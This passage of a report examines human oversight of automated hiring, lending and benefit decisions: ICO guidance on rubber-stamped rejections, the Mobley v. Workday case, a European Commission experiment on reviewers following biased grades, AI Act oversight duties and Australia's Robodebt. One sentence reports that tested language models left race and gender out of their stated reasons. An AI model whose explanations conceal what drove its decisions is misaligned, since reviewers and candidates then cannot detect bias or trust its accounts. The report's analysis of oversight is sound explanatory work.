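The problem probably extends beyond these employers. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections entirely. By contrast, the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 1 per cent of all businesses and 10 per cent of large ones reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO suggests that the overall figure is low because many organisations call their systems decision support and keep people involved. Its own hiring inquiry gives reason to doubt some of those labels.

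### Red, amber and green candidates

In one of the ICO's examples, a hiring manager sees each candidate's answers and an overall score of red, amber or green. She has been trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that she has rubber-stamped the red rejections, so they are solely automated decisions.

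Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply and the manager has about a week.

| Score | Candidates | What the manager does | Time | Who decides, in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 150 | Reads their answers for ten minutes each | 25 hours | The manager |
| Amber, read | 100 | Reads their answers for six minutes each | 10 hours | The manager |
| Amber, unread | 150 | Runs out of time and rejects them | None | The software |
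| Red | 600 | Sees the colour and clicks "reject", five seconds each | 50 minutes | The software |

The employer could truthfully say that the manager spent almost 36 hours on the round, an average of just over two minutes per candidate. But 750 of the 1,000 cases had no meaningful human involvement. To find this out, the employer would have to record the time spent on each file and compare high scorers with low ones.

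Two candidates can therefore get the same rejection email but have different rights. A candidate rated red is entitled to a review but may not know it, while a candidate rated amber is not entitled to one if the manager read their answers. The employers in the inquiry often gave candidates only general information about the tools or referred them to another company's privacy policy. They had not set up the legal safeguards for automated decisions because they did not think they were making any.

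### What Articles 22A to 22D require

British law used to ban significant decisions by software alone, with a few exceptions, as the EU's Article 22 still does. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of that article with four new ones. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

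Under Article 22A, anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was the product of profiling. Heavy reliance on a fit score is therefore likely to weaken an employer's claim that a manager made the decision. Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on automated decisions that use special category data, such as data about health, ethnicity or religion. Article 22D lets ministers specify, with Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful involvement in particular kinds of case. They can also add to the safeguards.

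Article 22C sets out the safeguards. An employer that rejects a candidate by software alone must give her information about the decision and let her make representations, which means giving her side and adding evidence. It must also let her obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO notes that people may use the last three rights at once, so an employer can handle them through one form or email address.

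Under the ICO's draft guidance, an employer should be able to explain an individual result and verify it. Its system should keep an audit trail of the main decision points and the factors the software considered at each. If the software considered alternatives, staff should understand why it did not select them. An employer that rents a tool will need the supplier's help with much of this, and should arrange that help before signing the contract.

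An email to a red candidate might read:

"Our software gave your written answers 38 out of 100. We interview people who score at least 60. Nobody here read your answers before we rejected you. You lost the most marks on question 3, because the software found little about what you personally did to resolve the complaint. It can miss this when an answer describes a team's work. If you disagree, you can reply to this email and add anything you want us to consider. Daniel Osei will read all your answers and can invite you to an interview. We are keeping ten interview places open until he has finished these reviews."

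The sentence about question 3 is acceptable only if the employer knows that those marks actually lowered the score.

The promise to keep places open matters because reviews can be slow. The employer normally has one month, but can take two more if the case is complex or the candidate has made several requests. It must tell her about the extension and the reason for it within the first month. A candidate whose review succeeds after three months might find that the graduate scheme has already started.

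Spot checks would not replace Osei's review, because candidates cannot ask for them. If a person checked 5 per cent of the employer's 600 red rejections, 570 candidates would still have no review. Spot checks can still reveal faults in the tool, as can mystery shopping, which the ICO also recommends.

The ICO's guidance on automated decisions is still a draft. Consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice* reported that the final version would follow in the summer. The ICO's own list of guidance in preparation, *Technology*, gave a date of winter 2026. Its report on advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance as forthcoming on 13 November. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* (2026) warns that the ICO's positions may change. Employers cannot wait for the final version, because the safeguards in Article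 22C are already law. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account in relevant cases, but Mondaq does not expect it to take effect until 2027.

### Reading every application or offering a review

The ICO says employers can either ensure a person is meaningfully involved in the decision about every candidate, or let the software decide and apply the safeguards. Employers can reasonably object that the first option defeats the purpose of the tool. The ICO accepts that these tools exist to reduce human labour and that using them means less human involvement.

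The objection is hard to answer for the company with 10,000 applications, because reading them all at six minutes each would take 1,000 hours, or about 27 weeks of one person's full-time work. In the ICO's example of good practice, a recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, and also has CVs and other material to weigh against the software's ranking. That is realistic for 60 candidates, but a company that promises it for 10,000 is likely to end up with a manager just clicking through the candidates marked red.

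The second option takes much less staff time. Suppose the software rejects 9,000 of the 10,000, and 5 per cent of them ask for a review that takes 20 minutes. The 450 reviews would take 150 hours, about four weeks of one person's time. Many employers in the inquiry already had procedures for contesting a hiring decision, which they could build on.

This saving depends on most candidates not asking for a review. If only 5 per cent ask, the system is working well provided the others understand and accept the result, but if they don't ask because the email told them nothing, the employer has saved money by withholding information that Article 22C requires. Better explanations may lead to more requests, although the ICO argues that they prevent unnecessary ones. An employer that chooses this option should budget for several times the number of reviews it expects.

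Article 22B can rule out the second option. If the tool uses what a candidate wrote about her disability, the employer needs her explicit consent. Otherwise, the decision must be necessary for a contract or required or allowed by law, and there must also be a substantial public interest. The ICO considers consent and contract unlikely to be suitable grounds for using personal data in most recruitment. An employer whose tool relies on such data will probably need to have a person make each decision or switch to a tool that does not use the data.

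For most large hiring rounds, the safeguards are the more realistic choice, as long as the employer admits that software made the decision. An employer can also combine the options, using automated decisions with safeguards for the first test and having people read everything from the next stage on. The ICO wants any human involvement to cover all candidates within a stage, so reading only the green applications is not enough.

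The ICO wrote to 16 organisations that it thought were probably using automated decisions, and all of them have committed to act on its recommendations, according to the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026). It has not reported whether they have done so. The ICO also expects employers to test regularly for bias and suggests they consider monthly reviews.

### Mobley v. Workday

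In the United States, rejected applicants are asking a court to decide whether software treated them unfairly. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023. More than 11,500 organisations use its software for personnel, payroll and purchasing. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and every employer rejected him. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* reports that one rejection arrived in the middle of a weekend night, which made him suspect that no person had read his application. The time suggests an automated email, but a recruiter could have made the decision earlier, or Mobley could have failed a kill question, which rules out applicants who give the wrong answer.

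Mobley and the applicants who joined him claim that Workday's tools disadvantage people because of race, sex, age or disability. They rely on disparate impact, a legal theory based on unequal results that does not require proof of intent. For example, if a tool passed 30 per cent of younger applicants and 20 per cent of equally qualified older ones, they could challenge it without showing that anyone meant to exclude older people. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they argue that the tools learned from past hiring data and apply shared screening logic across employers.

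Workday replies that its tools look only at job qualifications and that its customers make the hiring decisions. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination and found that Workday was not an employment agency, but she let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed people with age discrimination claims to join as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* describes her latest ruling, in June 2026, which let claims under California law go ahead even for jobs outside the state. She also kept a claim that the software uses employment gaps as a proxy, which could disadvantage people who have been ill.

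In September the applicants asked her to certify nationwide classes, so that one case could decide the claims of potentially millions of people. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age group as well. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's arguments that two companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. If customers only change the cut-off on a shared scoring model, the court could still learn a lot from a single test of that model. If they change what earns a high score, the results for one employer may not apply to another.

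Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair reason to doubt that the software caused any particular rejection. It is weaker evidence against discrimination, because most applicants for a popular job are rejected or hear nothing, whatever screening method the employer uses. To show discrimination, the applicants need to compare how often different groups pass the screening, and Workday says their expert could not do this for age because the data did not include applicants' ages.

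To stay in the age-discrimination group, people must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday says there is no evidence of this for most of the 15,000. An applicant would struggle to provide that evidence alone because the employer and Workday hold the records. In Britain, an employer that used only software to reject an applicant would have to tell her it had done so.

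Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. She has not decided whether the applicants can sue as a class, whether the tools disadvantaged anyone, or whether Workday is liable for how its customers used the tools.

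## The European Commission's experiment on hiring and lending: whether reviewers correct a biased system

An employer can have a person read every application and still reject a candidate unfairly if the reader accepts a biased score. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested whether professionals correct such scores. They ran the experiment for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, with 1,411 people who work in human resources (HR) or banking in Italy and Germany.

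### Real applicants for an invented job

In February 2023 the researchers recruited 528 members of the public in the two countries to act as applicants. As job applicants, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. As loan applicants, they received 100 points, which a fictional project tripled to 300, and decided how much to repay. On average, they completed 61 sums and repaid 108 points.

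The researchers then trained software on these results to predict which applicants would do well. The "fair" version used an applicant's age, education, income and interview score, which came from a short questionnaire about motivation and confidence. The "generic" version also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

That summer, each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, the HR staff for jobs and the bankers for loans. Of these professionals, 474 received recommendations from the fair system and 477 from the generic system, while the other 460 worked without software.

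Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. An HR professional earned 4 points for each sum the applicant had solved correctly, minus a wage of 100 points, and 100 points were worth €4.30. An applicant with 60 correct sums therefore earned the professional 140 points, or about €6. Bankers received whatever their borrower repaid. The researchers also paid the applicants according to these choices, so a biased choice could cost a real applicant money.

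The researchers told everyone who used the generic system that it took gender and nationality into account, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told the other group that the fair system minimised the influence of both. They also checked whether people had understood this and knew they were free to disagree.

The screen showed the system's grade beside each applicant's details, on a scale from two minuses to two pluses. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter paper on the same experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, gives this example.

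| | Applicant A | Grade | Applicant B | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male | + + | Female | − − |
| Age | 18–34 | + | 35–54 | = |
| Nationality | German | + | Italian | − |
| Education | Middle | = | Low | = |
| Income | High | + + | High | + + |
| Interview | Low | − | Low | − |
| **Overall** | | **+** | | **−** |

The two applicants have the same grades for education, income and interview. Anyone who read the table could see that B fared worse because of her gender, age and nationality. A recruiter who uses a language model may get much less help spotting such bias, because race and gender never appeared in the reasons generated by the models that Karvonen and Marks tested.

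### The professionals followed both systems equally often

Even when the system graded one applicant two levels above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from picking at random. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one. Gaudeul and colleagues had registered in advance a prediction that the fair system would have more influence.

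Suppose a biased system recommends the man in each of 100 pairs of equally good applicants, only because he is a man. A reviewer who corrected the bias would choose about 50 men, and one who always followed the recommendations would choose 100. A reviewer who follows 55 per cent of them chooses 55 men. Most of the bias is gone, but about five women still lose out because of a preference visible on the screen.

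Without software, the professionals chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54 per cent of the time, although 51 per cent of all the professionals had said they preferred men. Coming from the other country, rather than the professional's own, also lowered an applicant's chances by about 3.5 percentage points.

The fair system removed the advantage for women. According to the shorter paper, the generic system reversed it into discrimination against women. The full report's detailed results are less clear-cut. They show this reversal mainly among male professionals, and the report describes the gender grades as only marginally influential.

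The effect on nationality was clearer. The generic system made professionals less likely to choose Italians, and the change was larger among Italian professionals, who had not been biased against Italians when they worked alone. German professionals remained biased against Italians even with the fair system.

The researchers also tested whether fair software can help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. For example, a manager might hire a man unless the woman is at least two points better. If accurate software rates her 7 and him 6, the manager hires the man. Without the software, the manager might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. The researchers found no clear evidence of this effect. Professionals who had said they preferred women or Italians chose them more often, but this tendency was about as strong with either system as with none.

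### What following the software would have earned

Mark at the letting agency showed automation bias when he confirmed a score he should have questioned. These professionals mostly showed the opposite, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a system's advice even when following it would lead to a better result. The table compares the applicants they chose with those the software recommended.

| | Sums completed by those hired | Sums completed by those recommended | Points repaid by chosen borrowers | Points repaid by recommended borrowers |
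|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 59.1 | – | 109.1 | – |
| Fair system | 59.9 | 61.2 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Generic system | 59.9 | 64.8 | 109.8 | 119.8 |

Access to either system did not improve the professionals' choices. Those who worked alone did no better than chance. The software's advantage may be overstated, because the researchers trained and tested it on the same 528 people.

The table also suggests why the warning may have made so little difference. The generic system gave the more profitable advice, so the professionals had to choose between avoiding discrimination and earning more. Real employers and banks can face the same conflict if a biased model predicts performance better than a fair one. But little money was at stake in the experiment. An HR professional who always followed the generic system would have earned about 84 cents more, and a banker about 43 cents.

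The low rate of following also limits the main finding. If people already follow a system only 55 per cent of the time, a warning can't reduce its influence by much before they are ignoring it. The experiment was therefore not well suited to detecting whether people trusted the generic system less. It could have detected much greater trust in the fair system, but found none.

### What the professionals said about their choices

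Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone who had used software how fair it was. Average ratings were between 2.7 and 3.1 on a four-point scale in each sector and country, and did not differ significantly between the two systems. People who said they had relied on the software were no more likely to have followed it. An organisation therefore cannot find out whether its reviewers are independent just by asking them.

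The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals for an hour each. When fairness conflicted with the employer's interests, interviewees tended to put the employer first. One banker asked whose perspective to take, then answered, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Another participant said company policy determined whether to favour certain characteristics. Most did not know whether their employer had any organised way of preventing discrimination by AI.

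They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. One already had such a rule, which let staff at that company depart from a suggested credit risk if they had a good justification, such as having spoken to the customer and found them credible. The rule makes it clear that staff may disagree, but it could also let a banker favour customers who remind him of himself.

A more useful instruction for the experiment's HR staff might have read:

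"Ignore the overall grade if the grades for gender or nationality could have changed it, and compare the applicants on the other details. You may also depart from the grade if you know something relevant that the system did not use, but a general impression of the applicant is not enough. Write down the information you relied on."

The experiment did not test an instruction like this, so it cannot show whether guidance would have worked. But its results illustrate why an employer should check overrides as well as agreements. Suppose a reviewer overrides 10 of 50 recommendations that favour women and 2 of 50 that favour men. Her overall override rate of 12 per cent might look like a sign of independent judgement, but she is five times as likely to reject a recommendation when it favours a woman.

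Interviewees also believed they were better than AI at judging how an applicant's circumstances fit together, but they may have been wrong. The grades on the screen came from LIME, one of the approximate methods Douglas describes. LIME made the system appear to weigh each detail separately, when the system could combine them.

The interviews involved only 13 volunteers, so they can suggest reasons for the results but not show how common those reasons are. The experiment had a large sample, but the work was artificial. Recruiters rarely hire people to add up numbers, knowing only six facts about them. The professionals could not read a CV, call an applicant or ask a colleague, and nobody would hold them responsible for discrimination. The researchers collected the data in 2023 with a simple model that gave grades, and a fluent paragraph from a current language model might be more persuasive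 than a grade.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is weaker because reviewers in this experiment ignored much of the generic system's advice. Using the system without reviewers would have passed on all of its bias.

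### When reviewers do better

An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, mentions child welfare specialists who corrected faulty algorithmic advice. But it also describes a then-new experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

Earlier research that Gaudeul and colleagues cite suggests that reviewers' existing beliefs affect how much they rely on a system. Jussupow and colleagues (2021) found that only evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes in society relied less on a gender-biased system. Selten and colleagues (2023) found that police officers followed AI advice when it matched their professional judgement. Such officers would catch a mistake that conflicts with their experience but miss one that confirms what they already think.

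Good software can also correct people. Avery and colleagues (2023) found that AI could help close the gender gap in hiring, partly by correcting evaluators' beliefs about applicants. Overriding the software more often would have made the outcome worse in that case. Staff therefore need practice in telling good recommendations from bad ones, since training them to distrust every recommendation is no better than training them to accept every one. They need to see examples of both kinds and find out afterwards whether they judged them correctly.

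Hiring and lending staff rarely get that feedback. In the follow-up workshops, bankers wanted to compare past recommendations with what later happened. A bank can do this only for the loans it makes, and an employer only for the people it hires.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

In 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, listed twelve common but mistaken assumptions about human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. Two concern the technology, such as the belief that a system will hand unusual cases to a person. The other ten concern how people behave and work with machines. The Joint Research Centre's results bear directly on five of the twelve.

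| Assumption | Result in the experiment |
|---|---|
| Automation does not influence human judgement | A better grade raised an applicant's chances, even after the researchers allowed for the applicant's characteristics |
| People and machines work better together | Professionals with software chose no better than those without it |
| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | Professionals could see the grade for gender, but followed both systems equally often |
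| The people in charge of oversight know what to do | Interviewees asked for guidance on overriding |
| They have suitable intentions | Professionals' own preferences affected their choices, and interviewees put the employer first |

The EDPS still recommends explanations, along with clear interfaces, training and enough time for each review. An explanation can show a reviewer that gender lowered a score, but the reviewer also needs a reason to act on that information and an employer who wants them to act on it.

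The EDPS considers oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. This standard is stricter than the ICO's test of meaningful human involvement. A recruiter could meet the ICO's test for every candidate and still miss the same bias each time. Her employer can truthfully tell a rejected candidate that a person made the decision, but it should not add that she would have caught a biased score unless it has tested whether she can.

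The EDPS also warns against using reviewers as a fallback when a system fails. It cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls such people "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A bank might blame a loan officer for accepting a biased score, even though it gave him four minutes per file and never told him when to disagree.

### What the AI Act asks of overseers and employers

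Article 14 of the AI Act requires the companies that develop high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or override a result and to stop the system.

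Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems, such as employers and banks, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Appointing someone who understands the software but needs a manager's permission to disagree with its output would not be enough.

Both articles are in the postponed part of the Act, so they apply to hiring and credit systems from 2 December 2027, with the same exception for unchanged systems already in use.

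Under Article 14, overseers should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The article names no other psychological bias, although the professionals in the Commission's experiment more often ignored good advice, and sometimes followed their own prejudices. Training that covers only automation bias would miss both problems.

*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) examines three reasons for thinking human oversight makes decisions fairer: a person might catch biased results, take responsibility for them, or consider circumstances the system ignores. It concludes that the Act only partly supports these aims. Among other problems, the Act gives too little detail about how organisations should arrange oversight and how long it should last, and explanations can themselves encourage people to rely too heavily on a system.

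The Commission's experiment mainly provides evidence about whether reviewers catch bias. Even if they do this poorly, an employer might still need them to hear a candidate explain that she cared for her father during a career gap. The employer would then need another way to find bias, such as testing the software on matched applications. It would also have to let reviewers speak to candidates, which the professionals in the experiment could not do.

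### Whether the law should require tests of human oversight

The article in The Parliament Magazine proposes requiring developers of high-risk systems to run randomised controlled trials of human oversight before selling the systems. The developer would randomly assign reviewers to different conditions, for example good advice, faulty advice or none, and compare their decisions. If reviewers could not prevent a system's bias, nobody should use that system in its current form.

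The Commission's experiment is a strong argument for such trials. A company looking only at the design of the oversight would have expected it to work, because the reviewers were experienced professionals who had been warned about the bias, shown the grades and left free to disagree. The researchers had to compare the groups to find out that the warning had made no measurable difference.

One objection is that a trial needs many people. Suppose reviewers choose the man in 55 per cent of pairs with a biased system and in 50 per cent without it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, a developer would need about 1,560 choices in each group. If each reviewer makes 12 choices, the trial needs about 260 reviewers in total, and somewhat more because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. A large software company can afford this, but an employer with two recruiters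 cannot.

A trial by the developer may also be a poor guide to how a particular employer uses the system. Reviewers in a trial know they are being watched, and they might spend five minutes on each application, while the employer's staff have 30 seconds and a manager who complains about delays. The developer should therefore have to state the conditions under which oversight worked, including the time per case and the training, so that employers can check whether they meet them. The employer still has to test its own reviewers, which it can do with a smaller set of staged cases.

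The hardest part of such a test is deciding what counts as a mistake. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of software, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, that analyses recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 per cent. The main risk is that the software scores someone below their actual suitability. To test whether reviewers notice this, a developer needs to know how suitable the applicants are. The Joint Research Centre could measure this by counting sums, but most jobs have no such measure.

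A developer can avoid some of these problems by testing only whether reviewers correct a bias that the developer introduced. It could show them two applications with identical answers, lower the score of one because of the applicant's gender, and record whether they treat the two alike. This would not show whether reviewers can recognise the best candidate. It seems reasonable for the law to require this test of any company that presents human review as protection against discrimination.

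If reviewers fail the trial, the developer should change the system before adding more reviewers. In the Commission's experiment, removing gender and nationality from the model reduced the gender gap, while warning people about the generic system did not protect Italian applicants. The change also lowered the model's accuracy from about 92 per cent to 84.5 per cent. Removing those details does not guarantee fairness in other systems, because information such as an applicant's school or postcode can still reveal much of what the developer removed.

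## Australia's Robodebt: appeals that succeeded without stopping the scheme

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian government scheme that used software to reclaim benefits from people suspected of under-reporting their earnings. The software applied fixed rules and used no machine learning, but the scheme is still relevant to AI-supported decisions. Its main rule was simple enough for anyone to check by hand, and hundreds of people appealed and won, yet the scheme continued. An organisation that ignores appeals against such a simple rule is unlikely to respond better when people appeal against the decisions of a model whose workings it can't read.

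The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, began piloting the scheme in April 2015 and ran it until November 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the scheme's method was inaccurate and unlawful.

### How averaging created a debt

Centrelink calculates benefits by the fortnight, and recipients report their earnings for each one. The tax office has the employer's pay total, often for a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the software compared the two. In a process called income averaging, it divided the year's pay evenly among the fortnights and checked each share against what the person had reported. If the share was higher, the software inferred that the person had under-reported.

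In an invented case, Tess Nolan, a cook, earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights from July to December. She then loses her job and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefit, truthfully reporting no earnings. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which the software averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. In this example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200.

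| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| What Nolan earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assumes | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | None claimed | A$100 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | **A$400** |

Over 13 fortnights, Nolan appears to owe A$5,200, or A$5,720 with a 10 per cent penalty, but she owes nothing. The averages are wrong in both halves of the year, but the errors don't cancel out because she claimed no benefit while she was working.

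If the employer had given the exact dates of her job, the software could have spread the pay over the right 13 fortnights and found no debt. Averaging is accurate for someone with steady pay and correct dates. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explained in The Conversation that averaging is unlikely to be accurate for people without standard full-time hours. It is a particular problem for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

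A mismatch with the tax records was a fair reason to ask Nolan a question. But most mismatches were poor leads, according to the passages that Self Employed Australia, a campaign group, selected for its *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The scheme started with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. Staff had already reviewed about 20,000 files for each of those years, and the commission thought these reviews had probably found most of the real overpayments. The pilot results should also have worried the department, because they implied that about 60 per cent of the planned reviews would rely on averaging and so produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

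### Recipients had to disprove the debt

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer examined the file, talked to the recipient and, if necessary, used legal powers to get information from the employer. Staff used averaging only occasionally, often when the recipient agreed that it matched their real income. Under Robodebt, the department sent people to a website to explain the mismatch. If they didn't reply, or the system didn't accept their explanation, it averaged their pay and raised a debt.

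It did the same if they agreed with the tax office's figure. Nolan might well have agreed, because she did earn A$26,000 that year. To avoid the debt, she had to realise that the department would use this total to reach a false conclusion about her earnings from January to June.

To disprove the debt, Nolan might have had to find payslips from five years earlier, which nobody had told her to keep. An annual total cannot establish what someone earned in a given fortnight, as a lawyer told the Law Society Journal. The penalty had even less support, since it required evidence that Nolan had failed to report a change in her income. The department treated the averaged figure as enough evidence for both the debt and the penalty.

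The department could start collecting the debt before she had found the payslips. If a recipient hadn't arranged repayment within 28 days, it automatically deducted money from their benefit. It could also issue orders to take tax refunds from people who no longer claimed benefits, and software generated most of those orders.

The notice gave recipients a gross income figure and a period that might not match the one they had worked. A call-centre employee could have read these out to Nolan and told her how to upload documents, but could not have told her which fortnight she had misreported, because the department had no evidence about any single fortnight. A Centrelink whistleblower said in January 2017 that officers were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence that the person or employer had already supplied. If so, sending payslips with her original claim would not have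 helped Nolan.

A department that treated the mismatch as a lead could have written:

"The tax office says the Harbour Café paid you A$26,000 in the year to June 2013. You told us you earned nothing from January to June. Both can be true if you left in December. We are not asking you for any money. When did you stop working there? If you no longer have payslips, we will ask the café."

In 2023, debt letters still gave little information about why or how a person had incurred a debt, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

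### What happened when staff objected

In 2014, before the scheme began, Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department, expressed reservations about putting the proposal forward without testing (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). Once the scheme was running, a Queensland compliance officer named Taylor warned of its flaws, but The Canberra Times reports that her warnings went unheeded. A former Centrelink employee quoted by Riotact (2023) said that colleagues had raised the problem at staff meetings, and that their superiors told them "in very strong terms" not to.

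The whistleblower went to a journalist instead. The responsible minister, Alan Tudge, dictated a reply less than 15 minutes after hearing of the allegations, and it did not address the incorrect debts. The department publicly called the claims "incorrect" but also introduced a manual check, which the Royal Commission treated as a tacit admission that some of the concerns were valid.

Managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, so an employee who found a false debt reduced the total saved. Nolan's A$5,200 debt counted as a saving until somebody cancelled it. A later inquiry by the Public Service Commissioner, reported by AAP, found that senior leaders were intimidating and had created a culture in which employees felt unable to raise problems. Throughout 2016, briefings to the minister described unprecedented numbers of reviews and left out what staff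 were saying.

### Hundreds of rulings against averaging

Recipients who kept disputing a debt could take it to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reconsidered government decisions. It could look at new evidence and replace the department's decision with its own. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave his first ruling on Robodebt in March 2017, holding that averaging did not prove a debt.

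Other members agreed. The Canberra Times reports 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied by averaging and 114 in which it accepted averaging. Each ruling settled one recipient's case but did not oblige the department to stop using averaging in other cases. The split also meant a recipient's chances could depend on who heard the case.

The department neither asked a court to settle the question nor accepted the rulings and changed the scheme. In court proceedings over the scheme in 2021, Justice Murphy said that listening to the tribunal, or appealing against its decisions, could have spared many people financial hardship and distress.

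The New Daily (2023) reported from the commission's hearings that Ms Bundy, the manager of the department's appeals branch, had not read a key 2017 ruling. She said her branch could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. Another report by The New Daily (2023) described an email in which a colleague warned that not appealing against a decision that wiped out a debt would "open up Pandora's box".

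Accepting defeats without appealing cost the department little, while a court ruling against averaging threatened the whole scheme. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of just under A$2,000 each. If the 431 debts were of average size, cancelling them would have cost about A$840,000. This does not prove that officials weighed the costs this way, but it shows why an organisation should not let the people responsible for savings decide which defeats to appeal.

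The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the national government, could also have protected recipients who lost their appeals or never appealed. The Ombudsman was already looking into Robodebt when Carney ruled in March 2017, and the department had paused the scheme in January to fix problems. In April, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was consistent with the law, and it resumed.

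The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. According to the Royal Commission, the department tried to conceal this from the Ombudsman and falsely claimed that the scheme had since changed. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the department, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that Mark Withnell, of Human Services, had misled officials who were preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015. It cleared four other people of corruption. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors, because their key admissions to the investigation were inadmissible in a criminal court.

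In 2021, Justice Murphy said that the flaw should have been obvious but that he was not convinced the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, according to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021). The Royal Commission later uncovered the concealment, which complicates his view.

### How the scheme ended

Averaging ended only when the government faced a court case. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that parts of the averaging process broke social security law. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. In a statement in the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese links the end of the scheme to a Federal Court finding in late 2019 that it was unlawful.

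In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Besides making the refunds, it wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. That November, it settled a class action on the day the trial was due to start. Under the settlement, it paid A$112 million, including legal costs, as interest to some group members, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

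The Royal Commission's evidence then led to a second settlement. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, according to *New robodebt class action settlement* by Services Australia, the agency that replaced the Department of Human Services. About 125,000 people will share it, an average of A$3,800 each. The law firm handling the payments expects to send fixed amounts between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who choose an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

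People had to register for the new compensation, and late registration closed in May 2026. Cancelling the debts required no registration, so it also protected people who had never complained.

The Royal Commission knew of several people who died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them. It said that each death may have prompted the department to review that person's case, but that none led to a full review of whether the scheme was raising false debts.

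### Michigan's MiDAS

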